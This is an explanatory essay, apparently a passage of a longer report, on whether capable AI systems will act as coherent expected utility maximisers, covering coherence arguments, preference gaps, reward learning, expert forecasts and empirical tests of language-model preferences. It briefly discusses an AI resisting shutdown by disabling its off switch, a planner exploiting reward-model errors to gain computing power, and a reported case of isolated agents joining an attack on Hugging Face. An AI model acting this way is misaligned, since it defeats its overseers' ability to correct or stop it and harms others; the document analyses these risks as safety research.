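Even if everyone agrees on which outcomes count, an agent might be unable to rank some of them. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems cited in coherence arguments and found none showing that an agent must either behave as if it maximises expected utility or risk giving up something it wants for nothing. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes completeness, the axiom that an agent can rank any two lotteries. Arguments about losing bets limit an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky cites, applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

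Suppose A is a Fabergé egg, A+ is the same egg plus a dollar, and B is a family's long-lost wedding album. An agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between the album and either of them. This is a gap in the agent's preferences. If it found the egg and the album equally good, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. No single utility function fits these preferences, because B would need the same utility as both A and A+, while A+ would need a higher utility than A.

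The gap seems to expose the agent to a loss. It starts with A+, and someone offers it two swaps:

| Offer | Preference between the two | Without a rule | With Thornley's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap A+ for B | None | May accept | May accept |
| Swap B for A | None | May accept and end up with A | Refuses and keeps B |

Without a rule, the agent could give up A+ and finish with A, which is the same egg without the dollar. Thornley's rule forbids the agent from choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After turning down A+, it can't take A, but it can keep B, which it doesn't consider worse than A+.

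Thornley proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its own preferences if the agent knows which offers are coming, plans ahead and has transitive strict preferences. In this case, the rule could do harm only if the agent preferred A to B, because it would then be refusing something it wanted. But the agent also prefers A+ to A, so by transitivity it would prefer A+ to B. Both possible results of the first swap would then be worse than A+, so an agent that looked ahead would have kept A+.

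The problem also affects the other axioms. In his 2022 book of money-pump arguments, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson assumes completeness when he argues for transitivity, independence and continuity.

Shah replied that every theorem has assumptions, and that people needn't list all of them when they describe one in English. He also proved a small theorem: if an agent puts a price on every swap and nobody can exploit its preferences to drain its money, those preferences contain no cycles. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem, but pointed out that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than being an expected utility maximiser. By the end, they disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

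*A simple toy coherence theorem* offers a more substantial reply. It treats coherence as a matter of the preferences a system reveals by choosing. Whatever an agent feels about the egg and the album, it ends up with one of them. However, if it sometimes accepts and sometimes refuses to swap A+ for B, and does the same when offered B for A, a utility function can fit its choices only if the value of B depends on what the agent gave up to get it. This is closer to Shah's construction, where utility depends on the whole history.

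### Whether agents would close the gaps

An agent might have a reason to complete its preferences even if nobody tries to exploit it. Suppose a delivery system judges plans by speed and by cost, and prefers one plan to another only if it does better on one measure and no worse on the other. Each day it gets one of two offers, with equal probability. One improves speed by 10 points and worsens cost by 1, and the other does the reverse. The system ranks neither offer against its current plan, so it may turn both down and gain nothing. If it commits in advance to accepting both, its average daily gain on each measure is

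$$0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 1 = 4.5$$

The commitment is better on both measures, so the system prefers it. It would make the same choices if it added the two scores and maximised the total. A system that plans over many decisions therefore has some reason to act as if its preferences were complete.

This example shows a real pressure towards completeness, but the strength of that pressure depends on which choices the system faces. The system would accept both offers at any exchange rate between a tenth of a cost point and ten cost points for each point of speed, so the offers don't force it to choose a particular rate. Where no such gains are available, it has no reason to settle on a rate at all.

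Developers might also want to keep some gaps in agents' preferences. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025) describes training simple agents in grid worlds that contain coins and a button that delays shutdown. The reward function is designed to produce agents that have preferences between runs of the same length but none between shorter and longer runs. Such an agent could work well while it was running but have no reason to give anything up to run longer. Indifference between shorter and longer runs would be less useful, because a single extra coin in the longer run could make the agent prefer it. If capable agents tend to close their gaps, this method of keeping them willing to shut down could stop working when people need it most.

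### The price of never losing

Even if completeness is not a problem, the philosopher Adam Bales argues that a capable AI could do well without satisfying the other axioms.

No one has found a sure loss that follows from violating continuity, the axiom that nothing is infinitely better or worse than anything else. Suppose an AI considers some disaster infinitely bad. It will pay a penny to avoid any chance of it, however small, even one in a billion. No utility function with finite values fits this, because avoiding a small enough chance of a finite loss is worth less than a penny. The payments may look foolish, but each one lowers the chance of the disaster. The AI could therefore avoid every sure loss without maximising expected utility in the standard sense.

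Bales then asks whether capable AI would avoid even the losses that the other axioms prevent. A money pump works only if someone knows the AI's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right things to trade. Consistent preferences also don't protect the AI from someone who takes its money by lying to it, threatening it or understanding the stock market better than it does.

Successful organisations often tolerate inconsistency. Suppose a company's board has three members:

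| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A three-member board can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one, even if every member's own preferences are consistent. This is the kind of cycle that a money pump exploits. Yet many companies still decide by majority vote despite fierce competition. Presumably the cycle rarely harms them much, or voting has advantages that make up for it.

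Removing inconsistency also takes effort. A system that describes the world with 30 yes-or-no facts has to consider over a billion possible states, and with 300 facts there are more states than atoms in the observable universe. Bales doesn't think this settles the matter, because the system can use a simpler description or an approximate method. But any effort spent on becoming more consistent could have gone into something else, such as learning more about finance. More intelligence might not make a system more consistent either. People violate the axioms in various ways, while many other animals come close to satisfying them, possibly because a mind that notices more differences between options has more preferences to keep consistent.

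Designing a successor is also a problem for an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To make the successor consistent, the AI has to remove at least one of these preferences. If it reverses its preference for C over A, the successor will pay to swap C for A, even though the original AI prefers C.

These arguments are strong against the idea that someone will always exploit an inconsistency. They are weaker against the point that inconsistency can waste resources even when nobody profits, as when Omohundro's driver lost time and energy. Competition can also reward consistency without anyone intending it. If most of the teenagers in a class's pretend stock market trade only to make the prices show funny numbers, the prices will be absurd for a while. But those teenagers will soon run out of pretend money, and the classmates who trade consistently will then set the prices.

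Bales still thinks attempts to make AI more capable will probably push it closer to maximising expected utility, mainly in likely situations where exploitation is a serious risk. It might even look like a maximiser in most of its dealings with people, since they could exploit only some of its inconsistencies. This is close to Yudkowsky's view, which is about inconsistencies that people can detect.

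Bales also accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function. He says that to make useful predictions, a forecaster has to know something about which utility functions AI is likely to have. One way to find out is to study current techniques, on the assumption that AGI will come from their recognisable descendants. But the ideal-agent assumption was attractive because it seemed to work for AI of any design. If forecasters can't predict much from it without evidence from neural networks, it has lost some of that advantage.

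### How training produces values

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward in reinforcement learning mainly determines how training changes the network, which can learn from reward without ever representing it. He argued that people often misunderstand this and treat the reward function as a description of the goals the trained system will have.

For example, suppose developers train a network to find cheese in mazes, and the cheese is always in the top right corner. A network that seeks cheese and a network that heads for the top right corner would earn the same reward. So would one with a set of habits, such as turning right at junctions and backing out of dead ends. If the developers then put the cheese in the bottom left corner, only the first network will head for it. All three had the same reward function, so knowing the reward function isn't enough to predict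 what a network will do.

This is a good reason not to assume that training copies a utility function into a network, but it doesn't show that trained systems can't seek reward. A network that understands its training could learn to predict what earns reward and aim for that. Some critics would therefore weaken Turner's claim from "the system won't try to maximise reward" to "the system won't necessarily try to maximise reward". The weaker claim is easier to defend and still undermines the assumption.

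Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, doubts that anyone could write a fixed utility function for a complicated goal in the real world. His objection applies even to systems that plan deliberately.

His example is a machine that is supposed to maximise the number of paper clips in the universe. If its score depends on what its cameras show, it will do best by staring at paper clips, and looking away to make more will lower its score. Adding a camera could also break the scoring function. The alternative is to score the machine's internal picture of the world, which can include paper clips that are out of sight. But its designers would then have to know in advance how a future superintelligence will represent paper clips, and the scoring function could stop working if the machine found a better way to represent the world.

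Millidge concludes that advanced AI will have to learn its utility function from examples, probably with the same kind of neural network that it uses for everything else. Developers might then correct a misunderstanding by providing better examples, whereas a fixed function would stay wrong. But the learned function could generalise badly, or drift as the system has new experiences.

A learned function can still guide a planner, but it may do so dangerously. Suppose a planner uses a learned reward model to compare plans. The model accurately scores a hundred ordinary plans between 4 and 6, but it gives a score of 50 to a bizarre plan that is worth 0 and is unlike anything in its training data. The planner will choose the bizarre plan. The more plans a planner considers, the more likely it is to find such an error, so a better planner can produce worse results with the same reward model.

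Millidge thinks this limits how dangerous the system can be, because plans that exploit errors in the reward model will tend to produce incoherent behaviour. He may be right when the errors are random. But if the reward model is consistently wrong, the planner could competently pursue whatever the model scores too highly, such as gaining more computing power.

A system that learns its utility function can still maximise expected utility. If the learned function stays fixed and the planner uses it for every choice, the system maximises that function, even though nobody wrote it or wanted it. If the function keeps changing, the system may later undo what it used resources to achieve. Millidge's argument is therefore strong against a hand-written utility function but much weaker against an expected utility maximiser that emerges from training.

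### Many services instead of one agent

All of these arguments assume a single system whose preferences are worth asking about. In a 2019 report, Eric Drexler suggested that advanced AI might instead consist of many services, each with a limited task. One might design proteins, another translate documents, and another develop new services. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could do, without any one of them having long-term goals of its own.

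Suppose a city wants a new railway line. One AI service predicts passenger numbers, another draws up possible routes and a third estimates their cost. Officials choose a route, and other services plan the construction. The route planner might behave very much like an expected utility maximiser within its task, for example by minimising average travel time, but the whole collection of services might not behave like one at all, just as a board can have inconsistent preferences even when each director's preferences are consistent.

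Shah gives Google Maps as an example of a system that plans without seeking power. Critics reply that Google Maps uses a map people have given it, while a generally intelligent planner would have to build its own model of the world. If people followed plans too complicated for them to understand, the planner would in effect be acting through them. Leaving the final decision to a person is therefore a safeguard only if that person can judge the plan.

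Giving agents limited tasks doesn't guarantee limited behaviour. In August 2026, METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, although their developers had meant to isolate them from one another. Drexler's model remains possible, but developers would have to keep the services bounded, and many customers want one general system that can do a whole job.

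### What survives of the three claims about utility

The objections affect the storage, description and convergence claims differently:

| Objection | Storage: the system contains a score that guides it | Description: its choices fit some utility function | Convergence: the fit improves with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour fits | Survives | Survives, but predicts nothing unless someone limits the outcomes that count | Survives only if someone limits those outcomes |
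| Preferences with gaps | Survives, but there may be several scores instead of one | Fails for systems with gaps, unless utility can depend on history | Survives only if capable systems tend to close their gaps |
| Losses not worth avoiding | Survives | Survives as an approximation, mainly in common situations | Survives as a tendency of unknown strength |
| Learned values | Survives for learned scores, but not as a copy of the reward function | Survives for a planner with a fixed learned score | Survives, but is weaker if the score keeps changing |
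| Many bounded services | Survives within a service | May survive for each service but fail for the whole collection | Survives within a service, at most |

The remaining convergence claim is much weaker than a prediction of ideal agents, but if it is true, a capable system could still be dangerous. A system that reliably prefers a better chance of finishing its task has a reason to disable its off switch, even if its other preferences are incomplete and cyclic.

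## How well the method of future AI has been predicted

The claim that future advanced AI is highly likely to be neural networks is a forecast of how people will build a technology that doesn't exist yet. Researchers have asked experts for such forecasts since at least 2009, so we can compare some of the old answers with what has happened.

### Expert polls from 2009 to 2013

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes a survey of 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence in March 2009. The possible methods included neural networks, probability theory, evolutionary learning and a large hand-coded store of knowledge. No specific method had strong support from more than a few people, though probability theory had the most. The journal version, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), reports that a majority preferred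 to combine methods.

Most of these experts also doubted that an extra $100 billion a year would help much. Many thought progress needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few capable researchers. Several pointed out that well-funded efforts based on a single paradigm had failed before, such as Japan's Fifth Generation project, which built computers for logic programming in the 1980s. Since then, much of deep learning's progress has come from companies spending enormous sums on one family of methods, the approach these experts distrusted.

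*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) asked people at another conference how closely the first human-level machine would resemble a human brain. Of the 32 who answered, 8 expected a brain emulation, 12 something substantially inspired by biology, and 12 something completely artificial. This is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The answers also don't show how many people expected neural networks, because a deep network could count as inspired by biology or, since it learns so differently from a brain, as completely artificial.

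Support for brain emulation now looks much weaker. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined forecast of 434 people for *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016) is 1.3%. Yet brain research still made up a large share of work on artificial general intelligence as late as 2020. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 active projects. The four largest were DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, and the last two were academic projects to study and simulate brains.

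### The Müller–Bostrom poll

The best-known early poll is by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, contacted four groups between November 2012 and May 2013 and received 170 responses from 549 invitations:

| Group | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% |
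| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 65% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI researchers they could contact | 29 of 100 | 29% |

They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They then asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to developing it. People could tick as many of the 17 options as they liked, including these:

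| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms found by studying the brain computationally | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods then completely unknown | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

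The shares for all 17 options add up to about 474%, so the average respondent ticked between four and five. Respondents didn't have to say which approach would come first or whether any would be enough alone, so the 39.6% for neural networks is neither a probability nor the share of experts who thought networks were the most likely route. Someone who ticked "artificial neural networks" might have expected a network to do everything, or only to recognise objects for a logic-based planner.

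Müller and Bostrom asked the question partly to make people think about what such a machine would involve before giving dates, and they described the list of options as an eclectic mix without much significance. Some of the answers are also hard to take literally. About 30 people chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but only two said that the probability of such a machine would never reach 10%.

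About 60% of respondents did not tick neural networks, even though they could tick more than one method and deep convolutional networks had made their breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, just before or during the poll. Cognitive science came top, even though few respondents worked in that field. According to the results published online by PT-AI, the conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 107 respondents were computer scientists and only 14 were psychologists or cognitive scientists.

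On a more generous reading, many respondents had identified parts of the answer. Deep learning succeeded by combining neural networks with faster hardware and large datasets, and more than a third of respondents selected each of these. The published totals don't show what share selected all three, which could be anywhere from none to 35.5%. The respondents who expected an unknown method might also have been right. Neural networks were already familiar in 2013, but nobody had yet invented the transformer, the neural network architecture that came later.

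Some older poll questions assumed a particular method of building AI. Müller and Bostrom reprint a 2006 conference poll on when people would understand the basic operations of the human brain well enough to simulate human thought by machine. Only 5 of 89 respondents thought this had already happened. Developers have since produced programs that write software and prove theorems without that understanding, a possibility the question left out.

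### The AAAI survey

More recent respondents have seen what deep learning can do, and many still doubt that the current approach is enough to reach AGI. AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. About two-thirds worked mainly in academia, 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

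The question covered current approaches in general, not only LLMs, and respondents answered it before the results of 2026, including GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3. It is becoming less clear what would prove them right or wrong, because developers have kept changing the approach while scaling it up. If a model reaches AGI after years of new reinforcement learning methods and new kinds of attention, one researcher could call that scaling, while another could argue that it took the new ideas the sceptics had said were necessary.

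About 160 respondents, a third of everyone surveyed, said that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. The Decoder reports this as over 60% of researchers, but that percentage covers only the roughly 260 people, slightly more than 55% of respondents, who chose to answer the questions about reasoning. Of these, 61.8% put the minimum symbolic share at 50% or more, and 38.2% put it at 25% or less. They may not be typical of the other respondents, since 79% of them said that reasoning was relevant to their own research.

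The meaning of "half symbolic" is unclear. When an LLM uses Lean to check its proofs, the network may do nearly all the computation, but the guarantee that a proof is valid comes entirely from symbolic rules. Two people who agree on how the system works could therefore disagree on whether to call it 5% or 50% symbolic. We can safely infer only that many of these researchers expect explicit rules or logic to contribute substantially.

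### Why 76% and 95% are compatible

Metaculus forecasters seem far more confident in deep learning. *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* (Barnett, 2020) opened in June 2020. Around October 2024, it had 267 forecasters, with a median forecast of 95% and a mean of 84.8%. By November 2025, it had 274 forecasters and the median was still 95%.

The typical forecaster was very confident, but a sizeable minority was much less so, which is why the mean is lower than the median. At least half of the forecasts were 95% or higher, so the upper half averaged between 95% and 100%. For the overall mean to be 84.8%, the lower half must have averaged only about 70% to 75%.

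A person can accept both the AAAI majority's view and the Metaculus median, because they are about different claims. Suppose she divides up the ways that the first AGI might arrive like this:

| Route to the first AGI | Her probability |
|---|---|
| Scaling up today's approaches | 0.15 |
| Deep learning with important new ideas | 0.65 |
| A hybrid in which deep learning does most of the work | 0.15 |
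| Anything else | 0.05 |

She thinks scaling alone is unlikely to work, but gives deep learning a total probability of 0.95. To hold both views, she has to believe that if scaling alone fails, people will very probably add something to deep learning rather than replace it. Her figures put the probability of that at 0.80/0.85, or about 94%. Yann LeCun's position is roughly the same.

Her 0.95 also depends on counting the hybrids as "based on" deep learning, and falls to 0.80 without them. The Metaculus median is therefore harder to reconcile with the AAAI answers about symbolic reasoning than with the 76%. Someone who expects the first AGI to be at least half symbolic can give deep learning 95% only if they count such a system as based on deep learning.

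Metaculus forecasters also answer on the assumption that there will be a first AGI, whereas an AAAI respondent could call scaling unlikely to produce AGI only because they think nothing will. That answer would not be evidence for a rival method.

The two groups may still disagree, because many AAAI respondents might give deep learning much less than 95%. Finding out would require a survey in which the same people give separate probabilities to scaling, new kinds of deep learning, hybrids and systems with no neural network.

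### Who answers these questions

The people who answer polls about AGI are not a random sample of experts. Sandberg and Bostrom call theirs an informal poll of a self-selected group and advise readers to take it "with a large grain of salt". Two-thirds of the responses to Müller and Bostrom's poll came from the two groups connected with conferences they had organised or hosted. People who attend AGI conferences probably take the prospect of AGI more seriously than most of their colleagues do.

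Selection clearly affected some answers. Among the AGI conference participants, 46% chose whole brain emulation, while none of the most-cited researchers did. But Müller and Bostrom found no other significant difference between the groups in their choice of methods, which makes it less likely that conference participants alone explain the result for neural networks. This evidence is weak, because with 29 answers from the most-cited researchers, the survey could easily have missed a real difference of 15 percentage points.

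The AAAI sample may lean the other way. Academics don't usually train the largest models, and some have spent their careers on symbolic methods, so they may underrate what scaling can achieve. But researchers at AI companies have a financial and professional stake in the current approach. Metaculus forecasters choose which questions to answer, and people who already expect AGI from deep learning may be more interested in a question about it.

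These biases would matter less if we knew which groups had forecast the method correctly, but no AGI exists to check their forecasts against. Barnett's question is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2100. Forecasters who are wrong may never find out, so the site's usual system of scoring people on their results is of little use here.

One question in these polls has been resolved. Sandberg and Bostrom asked how likely IBM's Watson computer was to beat the human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* a month later. The median answer was 64.5%, and Watson won. That is a reasonable result, but we can't judge from a single short-range forecast about an existing machine whether 95% is the right level of confidence in the method behind a future one.

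### What past surprises imply

Deep learning's rise after 2012 surprised much of the field, so a critic can argue that another method may surprise today's experts in the same way. Symbolic AI once dominated the field too, and whichever method is ahead will always have the most impressive results until another replaces it.

This is a reason for caution, but expert opinions were widely spread in the 2009, 2011 and 2012–13 polls, and no specific method won majority support. The experts failed to pick out a method that was about to succeed, which is a smaller mistake than being sure of one that was about to fail. The Fifth Generation project is a better example of misplaced confidence, though it was one programme's bet and not the view of the whole field.

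Forecasters also have much more evidence now. In early 2013, the case for deep networks rested heavily on their ability to recognise images and speech. By 2026, networks could also solve research-level mathematics problems, write large amounts of software and learn unfamiliar games, and no method without a neural network had produced comparable results. The uncertainty of 2013 is a poor reason to doubt a forecast that takes this newer evidence into account.

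The possibility of surprise should still lower a very high probability somewhat. Suppose a forecaster gives deep learning 0.95 on the evidence as she understands it, but thinks there is a 0.2 chance that she has misunderstood what AGI requires, in which case she would give it only 0.6. Her overall probability is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88. The chance that AGI will use another method rises from 5% to 12%, but deep learning remains far more likely than any alternative.

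Forecasts about a particular kind of network deserve less confidence, because deep learning has produced surprises more often at that level of detail. Since 2017, transformers, training on human feedback and step-by-step reasoning have each changed what networks can do. AAAI notes that even five years earlier, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading system with English sentences, such as an instruction to choose the response that sounds most like Gandhi or Martin Luther King. A safety plan from 2020 could have been right about neural networks and still have missed one of the main ways developers now try to control them.

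## Whether trained models behave like expected utility maximisers

Language models let researchers test whether AI becomes more coherent as it becomes more capable. Researchers can give models of many sizes the same choice dozens of times and count the contradictions. Some studies examine which outcomes models say they prefer, some examine how models carry out tasks, and others measure how much a model's mistakes vary between attempts. A model can look coherent on one of these measures and incoherent on another.

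### Fitting utilities to a model's answers

The main evidence for growing coherence comes from asking models about their preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions of 500 possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of events by answering only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and also swapped the order of the options, to estimate the probability that a model would choose one event over the other.

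They then fitted a formula that gives each outcome *x* an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, which is the amount of random variation around that average:

$$p = \Phi(d), \qquad d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model chooses *x* over *y*, and *d* is the difference between their average utilities, scaled by the random variation. The function Φ turns *d* into a probability, which is 50% when *d* is 0, 84% when *d* is 1 and 98% when *d* is 2.

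For example, suppose a model chooses $10,000 over a car 84% of the time, and the car over a kayak 84% of the time. If we set the kayak's utility to 0 and every variance to ½, the denominator is 1, so the car needs a utility of 1 and the money a utility of 2. These utilities predict that the model will choose the money over the kayak 98% of the time, a choice that wasn't used to fit them. If the model instead chooses the kayak over the money 70% of the time, its preferences form a cycle and no set of utilities can fit all three results.

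Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities predicted new choices more accurately in larger models. Cycles also became rarer, falling below 1% of randomly sampled triples in the largest models. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of triples.

However, their accuracy score counts a prediction as correct if it gives the higher probability to the option the model chose more often. If the model chose the money over the kayak only 55% of the time, the prediction of 98% would still count as correct. High accuracy therefore shows that the ranking is about right, but it is weak evidence that the distances between outcomes are right, and expected utility requires those too.

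Their lottery tests do use the distances between utilities. They offered models gambles such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, and compared the utility of each gamble with the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes. The gap shrank as models became more capable, including when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should be close to the average utility of each likely Democratic candidate winning, weighted by their chances.

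The study also provides some evidence for the storage claim, that a system contains a score that guides its choices. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) had argued in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that AGI trained like current models could learn internally represented goals. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple formulas, called probes, to estimate an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity while it read a description of that outcome. The probes worked better on larger models. But a probe can find information that the network never uses. To show that a stored score guides the model's choices, a researcher would have to change the score and see whether the choices changed.

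### Sensitivity to order and wording

When GPT-4o has to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answers "A" whichever is option A. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as its way of expressing indifference when it has to pick a letter. It chooses $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000, regardless of the order of the options. Treating "always A" as a 50–50 preference also made the fitted utilities predict other choices better.

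Critics objected that in several cases the order of the options affected the answer more than their content did. The better fit doesn't settle the objection, because averaging over both orders would cancel out a habit of answering "A", whatever its cause.

The example also doesn't show whether GPT-4o is indifferent or has a gap in its preferences. If it found $3,000 and the car equally good, it should take $3,100 over the car. If it had a gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, it might keep answering "A" at $3,100 or even $4,000. The study treats larger models' greater decisiveness as a sign that their preferences are becoming complete, but a model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't leave a pair unranked.

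The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, altered the spelling and punctuation, relabelled the options or put the questions after a long software log. None of these changes was meant to alter what the questions were about.

A bigger change in wording had a larger effect. The fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life. When a critic reworded the question, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions. A co-author of the study replied that the new wording could describe different states of the world, but agreed that the models had no single utility function. He added that letting models reason before they answered brought the exchange rates much closer to one for one.

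Surveys of models' cultural values have a similar problem. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the results varied greatly with how the questions were presented, so minor changes in method could strongly affect the conclusions.

If a model has different utilities for each wording, its choices can still fit a utility function within each wording. That is of limited use to a forecaster, who wants to know what the model will do in situations that no experiment has covered.

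### Whether models work harder for what they prefer

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the fitting procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were policies and numbers of lives saved among different nationalities, religions and animal species. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, so this part of the earlier result holds up well.

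They then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for an imaginary competition. They told each model that the sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is indistinguishable from chance.

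This result alone could be consistent with the maximiser view. Saving lives in a low-ranked country may still be worth something to the model, so a maximiser might do its best in both cases. But the models were not doing their best. In another comparison, both versions of the task offered funding for treatment at a children's hospital, and adding a plea for effort to one version improved the work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task.

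The sponsor did make some difference. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written for no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that models had probably learned to avoid in training, so the low win rate may reflect safety training more than a general ranking of outcomes. They also cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences did predict their donation advice and which requests they refused.

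A model's stated preferences may influence what it recommends without affecting how hard it works. An agent that maximised expected utility in everything it did would base both its recommendations and its effort on the same utilities.

### Cycles and competing rankings

When a language model answers a question with one token, it gives each possible token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that economists use the same formula to model choices that depend on utility plus random variation. The scores can therefore always be read as utilities for that one question, so finding a utility function that fits a single answer is not very informative. Researchers need to test whether an outcome keeps the same utility when something irrelevant changes, such as its label. The study found coherence about economic content,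 but sharply distinguished this coherence from being unaffected by irrelevant features.

Tests of moral choices also give mixed results. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models 12 sets of choices between moral principles, varying how serious the situations were and the order of the options. In 36 of the 60 sets of answers, the choices fitted a single ranking. Only 8 met a stricter test, which required the model to make each choice at least 90% of the time. Only GPT-5.2 did well on the stricter test, and no model passed any of the tests in all 12 sets.

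Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked whether random variation around one ranking could explain such inconsistencies. They gave seven models every possible pair from lists of 50 jokes, moral dilemmas, cities and radioactive isotopes. If a model has one utility for each item and the same amount of random variation in all of them, its choices should satisfy this condition:

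$$P(A \succ C) \;\ge\; \max\bigl(P(A \succ B),\, P(B \succ C)\bigr)$$

whenever it chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time. Suppose it chooses A over B 70% of the time, B over C 80% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time. There is no cycle, because the majority choices still rank A first and C last, but the last figure should have been at least 80%. This is why a model can have very few cycles and still fail the test.

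All seven models broke the condition more often than chance could explain, on all four lists, even when the wording and option order stayed the same. However, this doesn't rule out the formula from Mazeika and colleagues, because it lets the random variation differ between outcomes. Suppose B always has utility 1, C always has utility 0, and A's utility averages 2 with a standard deviation of 3. The model would always choose B over C but would choose A over C only 75% of the time, which breaks the condition without any cycle.

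Cycles in a model's choices are harder to explain away. In a dilemma about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several consistent rankings and use different ones on different occasions, so its answers can form a cycle, as a company board's votes can. Their mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did.

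They connect these rankings with the conflicting values of the many people whose writing and feedback train a model. This is plausible for moral dilemmas but less so for cities, which have only one correct ranking by population. Explaining OLMo 3 7B's answers about cities took the equivalent of nearly five rankings, so some of the inconsistency must come from unreliable knowledge or methods of guessing rather than competing values.

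More capable models aren't consistently closer to a single ranking. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for moral dilemmas, while the smaller Gemma 3 12B needed about two. But for jokes, the larger model needed about three and the smaller model needed only one.

Tests of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms have also had mixed results. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that Tak and colleagues found widespread violations, but that models did substantially better with more reasoning tokens. It adds that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends treating such tests as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence that it has a stable utility function.

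### Consistent errors and scattered errors

A model that pursues the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake repeatedly, while a model with no stable goal should make different mistakes each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

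Suppose two saws are each supposed to cut boards 10 cm long, and each makes two cuts:

| | Lengths cut | Average length | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older saw | 12 cm and 16 cm | 14 cm | 16 | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| Newer saw | 9 cm and 13 cm | 11 cm | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |

The newer saw has a quarter of the older saw's error, but its cuts vary exactly as much. Its error-incoherence is four times as high only because its bias is lower. Error-incoherence can therefore rise without a system becoming more erratic.

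Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question. On questions where a model reasoned for longer or took more actions, a larger share of its error came from variance.

Questions that drew longer attempts tended to be harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. For science questions and programming tasks, the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

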